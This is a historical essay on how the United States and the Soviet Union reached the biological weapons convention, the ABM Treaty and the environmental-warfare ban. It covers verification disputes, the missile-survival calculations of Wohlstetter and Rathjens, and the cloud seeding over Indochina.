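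Both groups of experts quantified only the consequences of an attack. They could hardly have estimated its probability, because there had been no large modern attack to calculate a frequency from, and the governments that might launch one kept their programmes secret.

The figures' influence on governments is difficult to judge. The WHO report came too late for Nixon's decision. American officials read the Secretary-General's report, but their options paper summarizes it only briefly, in the part on diplomacy. The summary includes the experts' warning about proliferation and their conclusion that a ban on production would slow the arms race, but omits their comparison with nuclear weapons. In their own description of the weapons, the officials wrote only that a small amount of an agent could infect hundreds of square miles. The report was more prominent at the United Nations. In his foreword,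 Secretary-General U Thant urged states to join the Geneva Protocol, to affirm that it covered the use in war of all chemical and biological agents, including tear gas, and to agree to stop producing such weapons and get rid of them. The figures put the subject on the agenda in New York and Geneva, leaving governments to decide what sort of treaty they wanted.

### Separating germs from gas

Diplomats had treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject since the Geneva Protocol of 1925. In August 1968 Britain proposed that the disarmament committee in Geneva deal with biological weapons first. Britain tabled a full draft convention on 10 July 1969 and a revised one on 26 August. Many delegations disliked separating the two kinds of weapons. According to Nixon, only Canada had backed the British initiative before he did.

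The Soviet Union and its allies replied on 19 September with a draft covering both chemical and biological weapons. They argued that the Geneva Protocol and the General Assembly's resolutions had treated the two together, and that a separate biological treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. The worry was reasonable, because banning biological weapons, which few states wanted, would leave states with less to offer one another when they negotiated over chemical weapons, which many had.

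According to the State Department's history of the convention, the United States argued for negotiating on biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Chemical weapons had been used in modern war, and many states kept them to deter an attack or to retaliate. Those states would not disarm without reliable assurance that others were doing the same. Biological weapons presented "less intractable problems", so agreement on them should not wait. A lack of victims, which had made it hard to argue for bans early in the century, now helped, because hardly any armed force had built its plans around biological weapons or feared being caught without them. Laird had been making the same distinction inside the Pentagon. In the summer of 1969 he told his staff to stop using the abbreviation "CBW" because he considered the two programmes different.

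Verification was the main obstacle within the American government. The British draft provided for complaints and investigations under the United Nations, but not for routine inspections. The options paper warned that unilateral means alone could not detect violations, and that accepting an unverifiable treaty would make it harder to refuse one elsewhere. Vannoy told the October meeting that without on-site inspection the United States had "zero capability" to find out whether a country could produce the weapons. Kissinger asked whether Americans would be bothered by such inspections on their own territory, and was told there would be complications.

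The answer to the verification problem depended on the United States giving up the weapons before it decided on a treaty. The options paper argued that if the United States had already limited itself to defensive research, the British treaty would not further endanger its security. A Soviet violation would leave the Americans no worse off than without a treaty, and the treaty might restrain some other states. Richard Pedersen of the State Department argued briefly at the October meeting that once the United States had given up the weapons unilaterally, it could support the treaty for whatever benefit it brought. In November Nixon supported only the draft's principles, since nobody in his government wanted to accept the text as it stood. In February 1970 he extended the renunciation to toxins.

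The committee in Geneva made no progress in 1970. On 30 March 1971, the Soviet Union and its allies stopped insisting that chemical and biological weapons be banned together and submitted a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins. The American and Soviet delegations could then work out a common text, and they submitted identical drafts on 5 August. Supporters of a wider ban got a promise in Article IX to continue negotiations on chemical weapons, which did not produce a treaty until 1993.

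The final text was weaker than the British draft in some respects. Britain had proposed banning research aimed at producing agents for hostile purposes, as well as all use of biological weapons. The operative ban in Article I mentions neither, although the preamble condemns use and Article VIII preserves the obligations of the Geneva Protocol. The treaty forbids only biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. This was sensible, because vaccine makers and hospitals need dangerous microbes. It also means that whether a fermenter is legal depends on its owner's purpose, which satellite images can't show. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto.

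The General Assembly approved the convention on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none. France abstained because it considered the international controls inadequate and feared that the treaty might weaken the ban on using chemical weapons, but it outlawed biological weapons at home the following year. China, which had taken no part in the talks, called the convention a sham for leaving out chemical weapons. The US Senate delayed the convention for more than two years over the related dispute about herbicides and tear gas, then approved it unanimously in December 1974. Neither France nor China argued that the danger was unproved, and nobody in the final debates seems to have been troubled by the lack of a probability estimate.

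### What thin verification cost

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, which employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. When American diplomats asked about the outbreak, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. That year a team that included Meselson went to the city and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

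The Americans did not fully comply either. Wampler writes that a Senate committee found in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small stock of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order. He thinks such revelations may have encouraged the Soviet programme, but Biopreparat was already at work by then, so at most they confirmed a suspicion. The American defensive programme also caused mistrust, because it still allowed some offensive work for the sake of defence, and an outsider would have had trouble telling offensive work from defensive work.

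Ed Regis, whose history of the American programme Tucker was reviewing, called Nixon's decision naive and one of the great failures of recent politics, because the Soviet Union and others cheated. Tucker thinks this too harsh, since many more states would probably have sought the weapons if the United States had not discredited them. Neither claim is easy to test. The officials of 1969 had reasoned soundly about cheating. They expected that violations might go undetected, and American security rested on nuclear weapons before and after the treaty. They were less prepared for the science to change. Their low opinion of the weapons was based on the microbes of 1969. Within a decade of the signing, recombinant DNA technology, which lets scientists move genes between organisms, had raised the possibility of more effective weapons, and Soviet scientists worked on developing them.

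States then tried to repair the treaty. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information each year on relevant laboratories and outbreaks, and in 1991 they asked a group of experts to examine possible verification measures. The experts reported in 1993, and negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. By spring 2001 the chairman had a compromise text that provided for declarations of facilities, visits to them and investigations of suspected breaches. In July the George W. Bush administration rejected it. American officials doubted that the protocol could verify compliance, and feared that it would expose defensive research and drug companies' commercial secrets. The United States had the largest biotechnology industry, and its objections resembled the "complications" Kissinger had heard about in 1969.

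The Security Council procedure has not made up for the lack of verification. Russia was the first state to invoke it, in 2022, when it sought an investigation of American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for the proposal, and it failed. That December the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification on its agenda for the first time in two decades, and asked it to finish preferably before the end of 2025. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. In 2026 the convention still has no inspectorate. The yearly exchange of information remains voluntary in practice, and many parties send nothing. The next review conference is due by 2027.

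## What persuaded Washington and Moscow to limit missile defences?

Nixon could give up biological weapons in 1969 because most of his advisers thought them of little use. Missile defences were harder to argue against, since their purpose was to save lives. By the mid-1960s the US Army had spent a decade developing interceptors to destroy Soviet warheads in flight, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy them, and the Soviet Union was building its own system around Moscow. Opponents argued that a country that defended its cities would provoke its enemy and end up no safer. Both sides produced far more calculations than anyone had offered on biological weapons, but neither calculated how likely a nuclear war was.

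### Why defending cities could be dangerous

Nuclear deterrence works if each side could absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker. That depends on how many of its missiles would survive a first strike and then get past any defences. A government that defends its cities lets fewer enemy missiles through. It may only want to protect its people, but its enemy has to ask whether it could still retaliate after a first strike.

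Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would leave it with 100. If the attacker's defence stops 20 per cent of those, 80 get through. If the defence stops 80 per cent, only 20 do. The number that arrive is

A = N × s × (1 − d)

where N is the number of missiles the country owns, s the fraction that survive the first strike and d the fraction that the defence stops. To land 80 missiles against the better defence, the country needs 80 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2) = 4,000 missiles. Its enemy would then face 3,000 new missiles that might equally be fired first, and would have reason to add missiles and interceptors of its own.

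The figure of 4,000 assumes that the attacker adds enough weapons to still destroy nine in every ten missiles. If the attacker could destroy only 900, a force of 1,300 would leave the necessary 400. The country could also put four warheads on each of its existing missiles. The 100 that survived would then carry 400 warheads, and 80 would get through.

The result depends most on d, which nobody could measure. A realistic test would have meant firing hundreds of warheads and decoys at once while nuclear explosions blinded the radars, and a 1963 treaty had banned nuclear explosions in the air and in space. If the defence stopped only 20 per cent, the country's existing 1,000 missiles would already be enough. But planners tend to assume that the enemy's weapons will work well and their own badly. The Harvard scientist Paul Doty wrote in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (1972) that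 this habit runs through all strategic debates. So one country might build 3,000 missiles to beat a defence that would have failed anyway, while the defence's owner would not rely on it.

Defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. A hundred perfect interceptors would stop all of a 100-missile retaliation, but only a tenth of a 1,000-missile first strike. If both sides had them, each would know that whichever fired first would fare much better.

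None of this is an argument against defending missile silos. Interceptors around silos allow more missiles to survive an attack while leaving cities exposed, so in theory they make deterrence more secure.

### McNamara tries to convince Kosygin

Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, argued in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that the Soviet Union "would be forced to react" to an American defence by building more offensive missiles. He wrote that neither the risk of a Soviet attack nor the damage from one would be lower than before. He considered American forces sufficient if they could absorb a first strike and then kill 20 to 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry.

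McNamara also gave Johnson casualty estimates for a $10 billion defence. If the Soviet Union did not respond to the defence and the United States struck first, 70 million Soviets and 15 million Americans would die. He said Moscow could not accept that and would build up its forces until it could again kill about 80 million Americans. His argument combined these estimates with a confident prediction of what the Soviet government would do.

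In January 1967 Johnson met all the past and present presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors. They considered whether a nationwide defence against a Soviet attack would work and whether to build it. Doty reports that the answer was no, without dissent, although a minority favoured a thin defence against China.

The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was much less receptive when he met Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, that June. Read's official summary, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, describes a lunch at which McNamara urged Kosygin to accept limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension. He was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had said that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, and thought this was a commercial way to look at the problem.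 Earlier that year he had told the British that if every country perfected its defences, mankind could live in peace.

Kosygin had identified the premise behind McNamara's argument, that an attacker could always add missiles more cheaply than the defender could stop them. If an interceptor cost less than the missile it stopped, a country could build defences faster than its enemy could build missiles, and the enemy might give up. American studies supported McNamara's premise, but they relied on estimates of how well interceptors would work.

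Two days later Johnson tried again. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said he had held back from authorising a full defence so that the two governments could talk, and asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin offered to bring experts from Moscow if Johnson really wanted to discuss disarmament, but saw little prospect of progress while the Vietnam War continued.

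### A warning and a deployment in one speech

McNamara made the argument publicly in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. His *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) began by calling the possibility of thermonuclear war the gravest problem an American defence secretary must face. The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) quotes the passage in which he described an "action-reaction phenomenon". If the United States built a heavy defence, he said, the Soviets would have a strong motive "to so increase their offensive capability as to cancel out our defensive advantage".

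In September 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the United States would build a light missile defence, called Sentinel, against a hypothetical Chinese attack. He described the grounds for it as marginal. The administration never published its reasoning, but the Joint Chiefs and leading senators had been demanding a defence, and four days earlier Nixon had threatened to make it an issue in the 1968 election. An expert at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the air force, told Time, in *Defense the Missing Card*, that the decision was mainly diplomatic because it gave the United States a card to play that it had lacked.

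In March 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe explained in *Scientific American* why even a limited defence might fail. A light balloon travels as fast as a heavy warhead above the atmosphere, so an attacker can surround each warhead with decoys that are hard to distinguish from it on radar. Short lengths of wire can hide warheads in a cloud of radar echoes, and a nuclear explosion at high altitude can black out the radar. The attacker can choose among these methods after seeing what the defender has built. Readers could follow the physics without secret data and see why successful tests against single missiles would prove little.

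*Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Baucom, 1989), an official history, finds that the public ignored missile defence while it was only research and began to argue over it when deployment was near. The argument started when the army began to acquire land for missile sites near Boston, Chicago and other cities, and people who hadn't opposed the strategy objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes.

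### Five per cent or twenty-five?

Nixon halted work on Sentinel soon after he took office, and on 14 March 1969 he announced its replacement, Safeguard. It used much the same equipment, but its main task was now to protect America's land-based Minuteman missiles. The administration conceded that it could not protect cities from a Soviet attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), a newsletter critical of Safeguard, says officials reasoned that nobody could object to defending the deterrent itself.

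This change weakened the action-reaction argument, which was about cities. The administration now had to show that Minuteman was in danger and that Safeguard could protect it. Doty points out that scientists who supported Safeguard focused on the danger, while those who opposed it focused on whether the system would work.

The danger came from the SS-9, a large Soviet missile. In May 1969 the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, estimated that the Soviets could have 500 of them by 1975, each with three warheads. *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (The Press, 1969) reported that possibly "fewer than 100" of more than 1,000 American missiles would survive an attack. Foster was describing what the Soviet Union could build, rather than what it probably would. It had just over 200 SS-9s at the time, and by late 1971 Americans had still not confirmed a Soviet test of warheads that could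 each strike a separate target.

The most famous dispute was between Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, and George Rathjens, a former Pentagon weapons analyst. Wohlstetter calculated that 5 per cent of the Minuteman force would survive an attack in the mid-1970s, while Rathjens calculated that 25 per cent would. Both considered a force of roughly 420 to 500 SS-9s, but they did not choose the same values for the other factors, which were the number of warheads on each missile, the warheads' accuracy and power, and the blast a silo could withstand.

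Wohlstetter also assumed that the Soviets could detect a failed missile and quickly retarget another to replace it, a tactic called reprogramming. He called the methods well known. Rathjens replied that he knew of no reason to think the Soviet Union used the technique, and did not believe that the United States did either.

A simplified calculation, which is neither man's own, shows how much this assumption could matter. Suppose an attacker aims one warhead at each of 1,000 silos, one missile in five fails, and each warhead that arrives has a 95 per cent chance of destroying its silo. Without reprogramming, the attacker destroys 0.8 × 0.95 = 76 per cent of the silos, and 240 missiles survive. Reprogramming other missiles to replace every failure would leave only 50 survivors and take about 1,250 warheads in all, and 420 SS-9s could carry 1,260. Without reprogramming, sending each silo two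 warheads from different missiles would leave about 58 survivors but require 2,000 warheads.

Critics of Safeguard thought this dispute was about the wrong question, because even 5 per cent of Minuteman was 50 missiles, and the Soviets also had to reckon with American bombers and submarines. A more basic weakness was that Safeguard depended on a few large radars, which an attacker could destroy first. Garwin argued that the system would help only against a narrow range of Soviet forces, because Minuteman did not need defending if the Soviets had too few SS-9s to threaten it, and about 10 per cent more SS-9s could overwhelm the defence.

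In August 1969 the Senate split evenly on the critical vote, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in Safeguard's favour.

### The 1971 inquiry

In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) to investigate his opponents' professional conduct. Operations research is the mathematical study of how to run complex activities, a field that grew out of military work in the Second World War. Wohlstetter was a member of the society, but the scientists he complained about were not, and they declined to take part.

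The society's committee published its findings in September 1971, praising Wohlstetter's calculations and criticising those of Rathjens and several others. A statement in the Congressional Record, *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation*, quotes the charge that Rathjens was guilty of "specific abuses of professional standards". Donald Rumsfeld, then a White House counsellor, wrote to congratulate the society's president. Five members of the society's council had opposed publication, partly because they did not think the society should act as a court.

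The committee had identified real errors and made the assumptions behind each number easier to see. But it didn't assess whether Safeguard would work, the subject of the opponents' main argument. It also applied different standards to the two sides. It allowed Wohlstetter to assume reprogramming, the retargeting of standby missiles, because he hadn't claimed that either country could do it yet, and devoted nine pages to explaining how it might be done. Doty objected that the Soviets would have to choose the missiles and retarget them within seconds, and would need many test salvoes before they could trust the method.

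The committee held Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, to a much stricter standard. Panofsky doubted a tactic called pin-down, in which the Soviets would explode submarine-launched warheads over the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles from launching while other warheads were on their way. The committee said that anyone who disputed the threat had to consider "all reasonable tactics" and show that none would succeed. Garwin replied that the committee had put the burden of proof on the wrong side, since nobody had described a tactic that would work. Few scientists could meet the committee's demand, because an imaginative opponent can always suggest another tactic.

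Readers of the society's journal were divided. In *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), the mathematician Truman Botts called the committee's general advice to analysts "impressively balanced". Douglas Brooks, an operations researcher, agreed about the general advice but thought that the small differences over Minuteman had "no real significance". He argued that planners should choose a combination of weapons that would still deter an attack even if their predictions about any one weapon were wrong. He thought greater precision would not help them much, because they could not predict the performance of weapons that did not exist.

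### What calculation could not supply

During the Second World War, Allied analysts could calculate with real data. They knew how German V-2 rockets flew because the Germans were firing them at England, and they knew how often their own artillery shells failed. Baucom describes a British scheme to shoot down V-2s by firing a barrage of shells into their path. A likely hit would take about 320,000 shells. About 2 per cent of them, or 6,400, would fail to explode in the air and fall on London, where they would do more damage than the rocket. The Allies dropped the idea.

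Nobody had comparable data about a nuclear war. Doty wrote that analysts had replaced operational data with assumptions, and that faster computers let them turn doubtful assumptions into very precise answers. He thought such calculations useful for designing weapons and planning tactics, but believed the decision to build a system had to rest on judgement.

None of these numbers measured how likely a Soviet attack was. The figures of 5 and 25 per cent were both estimates of what would happen to Minuteman if the Soviets struck in the mid-1970s with a certain force. Supporters said that the United States had to prepare for what the Soviets could do, and opponents said that no sane planner in Moscow would risk the country on untested tactics. The opponents were making a claim about probability, but they did not put a figure on it.

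### Ideas or bargaining?

By the spring of 1968, less than a year after Glassboro, Moscow was willing to discuss limits on defences. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) until November 1969. When they opened in Helsinki, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, worried that missile defences were destabilising.

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) attributes this change largely to experts. Adler argues that the theory of nuclear arms control was worked out by an American "epistemic community", a network of people with recognised expertise who share beliefs about causes and about what policy should achieve. Since there had never been a war between nuclear powers, leaders' expectations about one depended on theories and models. The American government adopted the community's ideas as the basis for negotiation, the ideas spread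 to the Soviet Union, and the two governments built them into the treaty.

Doty believed that private discussions over several years had greatly helped to shift Soviet opinion. He had taken part in such meetings, so he had inside knowledge but also a motive for thinking they mattered. A Soviet diplomat told an American official privately that there had been a long debate within his government. The diplomat thought Johnson had made a mistake at Glassboro by having McNamara present his case to so many people, and had found McNamara more convincing in private.

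But Moscow may simply have wanted to limit American defences because it feared American technology. Its position softened soon after the United States announced Sentinel in September 1967, and it could adopt the language of stability because Americans already used it. The Soviets were also losing confidence in their own system. American intelligence analysts concluded in August 1970 that Moscow had cut back its plans for defending the capital, probably because it recognised that a determined attack could saturate or exhaust the defence.

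The American documents make it hard to believe that theory persuaded the White House. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) reproduces a memorandum of 23 May 1969 in which Henry Kissinger told Nixon that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because it would improve the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after an American first strike. Kissinger therefore accepted McNamara's main premise, that defences threaten retaliation, but he wanted the United States to keep that advantage. He worried that a president facing a stronger Soviet retaliatory force would have less resolve in a crisis. In June 1972 he told Congress that limiting defences would reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive missiles, an argument close to McNamara's.

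Nixon and Kissinger wanted Safeguard mainly because they hoped to trade limits on it for limits on the growing Soviet missile force. They also wanted a deal in time for the 1972 election, according to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative at the talks. Nitze had lobbied for Safeguard and agreed that it was useful leverage, but feared that Congress would cut its funding and leave the Americans with nothing to trade.

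Congress never fully funded Safeguard, the American missile defence system. Many members disliked its cost, its technical problems and the prospect of an arms race. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed, among other options, that each side defend only its capital. The historian William Burr thinks the White House may have expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have helped it to get more money for Safeguard. Instead the Soviets showed interest. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird worried that if Congress found out, it would be hard to persuade senators to pay for twelve sites when Moscow was ready to settle for one.

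The Americans then asked for sites to protect missiles as well, although Kissinger admitted privately that he had "no military rationale" for them. The 1972 treaty allowed each side to defend its capital and one missile field. Congress refused to pay for a site in Washington and the Soviets did not want one for their missiles, so neither side gave up much when they agreed in 1974 to have only one site each. The Soviets kept the defence of Moscow, and Congress soon closed the American site in North Dakota.

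Cost and domestic politics explain most of what the United States gave up. It was unlikely to get a nationwide defence, so it gained by ensuring that the Soviet Union didn't build one either. Adler's thesis is more useful for explaining why defences became a subject for negotiation at all. In 1967 Kosygin thought it strange to restrict weapons that protected people, but five years later his government signed a treaty restricting them. Experts had provided a reason that both governments could give in public, whatever each hoped to gain.

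### Did the Soviets react?

The main factual claim behind the treaty was that each side built weapons in response to the other's. In *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne argue that the record since the 1960s doesn't support the popular version of this claim. They accept that the two countries responded to each other in some ways. But they deny that the United States was the main cause of an arms race, and say they found "virtually no empirical evidence" that American restraint produced restraint elsewhere. Many of the former officials they interviewed cited a remark by Harold Brown, the defense secretary under President Carter: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

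After 1972, neither side showed the restraint in offensive weapons that the theory behind the ABM Treaty predicted. The Soviet Union had deployed the SS-18, a new heavy missile, by 1975, even though the treaty strictly limited American defences. An interim agreement signed along with the treaty capped the number of launchers on each side, but not the number of warheads on them. The United States had developed multiple warheads partly to overwhelm Soviet defences, and it continued to deploy them after the treaty had banned large defences.

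McNamara argued that the Soviets would respond to an American missile defence by adding offensive weapons, and the Pentagon's own response to Soviet defences is good evidence for his claim. In the mid-1960s it sped up work on Poseidon, a submarine missile with many warheads, as a hedge in case the Soviets deployed a full-scale defence. One of the systems that alarmed American officials turned out to be for shooting down aircraft, not missiles.

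McNamara claimed that a country facing a large new defence would build more weapons, and the American response to Soviet defences suggests that this can happen. Trachtenberg and colleagues mostly attack a different claim, that a country will stop building if its rival does. A government may have many other reasons to build missiles, so it may build more in response to a threat and keep building after the threat goes away. Because the treaty prevented a nationwide American defence, critics can't show what the Soviet Union would have built against one, and supporters can't show that the treaty held Soviet forces down.

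### Defences that did not yet exist

The negotiators also had to decide how to treat lasers and other technologies that might one day replace interceptors. Burr's documents show that this was among the hardest parts of the talks. The treaty banned both sides from developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. For fixed systems on land, the parties added Agreed Statement D. It said that if either side created a defence based on "other physical principles", with components that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars, the parties would discuss specific limits and amend the treaty to include them. Until then, neither could deploy it. Research on fixed land-based lasers could continue.

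Under the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, a new weapon stayed legal until governments agreed to ban it. Agreed Statement D reversed this by prohibiting new kinds of missile defence until Washington and Moscow both agreed to allow them. A country that wanted to deploy a laser defence therefore had to persuade its rival first, and the ban applied without anyone having to show that a laser would work or be dangerous.

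The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's ban on developing and testing space-based defences became a problem for President Reagan, who in 1983 announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence that included weapons in space. In 1985 his administration argued that the ban covered only the kinds of system known in 1972, because Agreed Statement D dealt separately with future technologies. Several of the original negotiators rejected this new reading. They held that the ban covered every technology and that Agreed Statement D only closed a gap for fixed systems on land. The Clinton administration returned to their reading in 1993.

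President George W. Bush decided to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. His administration considered it a relic of the Cold War and wanted to defend the country against missiles that Iraq or North Korea might build. It planned interceptors in Alaska and tests that the treaty did not allow. Russian president Vladimir Putin still saw the treaty as a source of stability. Either party could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. Bush gave notice in December 2001, three months after the terrorist attacks of 11 September, and the treaty ended in June 2002. The United States did not have to convince Russia that the new threat was real or estimate how likely it was.

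At first there was little sign of an arms race. In May 2002, three weeks before the American withdrawal took effect, Bush and Putin signed a treaty to reduce their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. The United States went on to build a defence with only a few dozen long-range interceptors, far too few to stop a Russian retaliation. But in March 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences, including a gliding warhead and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and said Russia had developed them in response to the withdrawal. He would have had reason to blame the withdrawal even if Russia had wanted the weapons anyway.

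## What persuaded states to ban weather and environmental warfare?

Experts had disagreed over many calculations about missile defences, but when governments took up environmental warfare a few years later, they had almost no data from which to calculate the risks. The 1976 convention, ENMOD, was meant to prevent attacks such as steering a hurricane or setting off an earthquake, neither of which anyone had done. Rainmaking was the only modern technique that armed forces had tried in war, and they could not show how much rain they had made.

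### Rain over Indochina

From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam. Crews flew to storms that had already formed and burned canisters to fill them with tiny particles, around which moisture could gather until it was heavy enough to fall. *Limiting the Misuse of the Environment during Peacetime and War* (Vöneky, 2020) states that the military wanted a longer and wetter monsoon to make roads impassable, flood supply routes and hamper anti-aircraft missiles.

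In March 1974 Dennis Doolin, a Pentagon official, described the programme to a Senate subcommittee in secret. The Ann Arbor District Library's *Weather Warfare In Southeast Asia*, a press report from that year, gives his count of 2,602 missions from a base in Thailand and the Pentagon's claim that seeding had raised local rainfall by up to 30 per cent. But Popular Science's *With Operation Popeye, the U.S. government made weather an instrument of war* reports that senators also heard the programme's success was "certainly limited" and "unverifiable". The programme cost about $3.6 million a year, a tenth of what the United States had been spending on biological warfare.

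Nobody can directly measure how much rain seeding adds. An analyst has to estimate how much would have fallen anyway, and the crews were seeding storms that might well have rained without them. Even without seeding, one monsoon month can easily be 30 per cent wetter than another. Comparing seeded storms with similar unseeded ones would give a better estimate, but after 80 years of cloud seeding, researchers are still trying to establish how well it works. Even a reliable rainfall figure would not have shown how many trucks the mud had stopped.

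Some of the stories about the programme were more alarming and less certain. Press reports said the Americans had added chemicals to make the rain acidic enough to damage radars and trucks. *Negotiating a treaty on environmental modification warfare* (1978), a study of the ENMOD talks, mentions a former Pentagon consultant's claim that the United States had also tried to cause a drought in Cuba by making clouds drop their rain before they reached the island. Pentagon sources denied the claim.

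### Senator Pell's resolution

The seeding first became public in 1971. Senator Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island asked the Pentagon about it, and three months later its research director, John Foster, replied that the information was classified. Pell published the correspondence, according to Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War*. Early in 1972 he and 13 other senators proposed a treaty banning geophysical warfare and research for it. That April Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told a Senate hearing that the United States had "never engaged in that type of activity" over North Vietnam, but in July the *New York Times* reported that it had.

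Pell held hearings later that month. He argued that governments should ban geophysical warfare before anyone developed techniques that would lead to escalation. The administration's main witness, a State Department science official named Pollack, opposed the resolution because nobody was sure what the technology could do or how to verify a treaty, as he later reminded Henry Kissinger in *Action Memorandum*. In 1899, Captain Mahan had made much the same case against banning gas shells.

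In the same month, though, the government renounced the hostile use of climate modification, even if someone later proved it feasible. The Federation of American Scientists dates this promise to July 1972. It is an unusually clear case of a state giving up a weapon before learning whether it was possible. But the promise did not cover rainmaking, the only technique the United States had used, because climate is a region's long-run weather pattern, and making rain fall on a road for an afternoon does not change it.

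In February 1972 the Under Secretaries Committee, a US interagency group, advised President Nixon to keep military options for weather modification open if there was convincing evidence that using weather against an enemy was essential to national security. If it was only "possibly useful", most members favoured early consideration of a ban. This put the burden of proof on the armed forces, and the Defense Department dissented. In May Nixon put off a decision about military use.

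The Senate passed a version of Pell's resolution in July 1973. Later that year Pollack told Kissinger that he doubted his own testimony was still credible, though the technology was no better understood than when he had testified. The testimony did not address Pell's argument for acting early, and it did not fit the department's own conclusion that physical limits made weather a poor weapon.

### What the Pentagon could do

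In 1974 the Department of Defense reviewed the whole field for the White House. It found that no one could yet alter the oceans, the solid earth or the ionosphere (the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere) in a controlled and militarily useful way. Work on fog and rain was the most advanced, but even there the department called the state of the art "minimal". The department's only operational programmes cleared fog. The army used helicopters, and the air force used dry ice and propane.

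The study also judged that climate modification had limited military use, because nobody could predict the size of the effect and the enemy would probably notice. It considered changing the oceans too large an operation. Disturbing the ionosphere seemed more promising, because it might interrupt an enemy's radio communications and hide missile launches. The study favored continued research so that another country's breakthrough would not surprise the United States.

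The State Department's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting* show that officials had little evidence when they discussed their options on 28 August 1974. Kissinger asked what a ban on the most serious techniques would cover. Robert Ingersoll of the State Department replied that it would cover things like tidal waves, which the United States could not make, though he thought it could create earthquakes. About what might become possible, he said, "we're just speculating." Kissinger doubted the claim about earthquakes, recalling that people had expected a nuclear test in the Aleutian Islands to cause one, but it had not. Another official said the method would work only if the enemy first moved onto the fault.

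American officials could accept no restraints, ban only techniques with "long-term, widespread, or especially severe effects", or ban all hostile uses. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) wanted the full ban. The office of the defense secretary preferred the partial ban, which would leave the armed forces free to use rain and fog as tactical weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted no restraints, but according to *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, they conceded that the partial ban would not seriously damage the American military posture.

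In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger recommended the middle option to President Ford but acknowledged that critics would say the United States was offering to ban only theoretical techniques, and not "the things we know how to do and have done". He also thought the military case for keeping rainmaking was not very strong. His main argument for the option was about verification, since other countries might detect the preparations for a large operation, while a single aircraft could seed clouds unnoticed. Ford agreed, and in October Kissinger told the departments to negotiate on that basis in *National Security Decision Memorandum 277*.

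Verification was difficult, but that cannot be the whole explanation. In 1972 the United States signed the biological weapons treaty even though its officials had said they could not detect violations without inspections. By then it had already given up biological weapons, whereas in 1974 the Pentagon still wanted to keep rainmaking.

### The Soviet proposal and the common draft

At the Moscow summit in July 1974, Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to discuss "the most effective measures possible" against the dangers of environmental warfare. The Carnegie Council's *environmental war* quotes Edith Brown Weiss of the Brookings Institution, who pointed out that this wording implied some uses of the techniques were acceptable.

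Before the talks began, the Soviet government asked the General Assembly in August to take up the subject, and in September it submitted its own draft convention, which had no threshold. The draft prohibited some acts that armies had practised for centuries, such as flooding land and burning vegetation. Introducing the proposal, the Soviet delegate, Malik, spoke of redirected hurricanes, holes in the ozone layer, artificial tidal waves, melted ice caps and sound that could unbalance people's minds. A hole in the ozone layer would expose people beneath it to more ultraviolet light, but Malik had no example of anyone making one. He also mentioned herbicides and firestorms, which had already destroyed forests in Vietnam.

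American officials could only guess at Moscow's motives. Kissinger suggested that the Soviets had wanted something to sign at the summit, that they feared American technology and hoped to learn about it, or that they had discovered something and wanted to stop others from following. He thought one of the first two explanations was more likely. His adviser Helmut Sonnenfeldt added that neither country wanted to spend billions of dollars on projects that might be useless, which was a sensible reason for a mutual ban whether or not the weapons worked.

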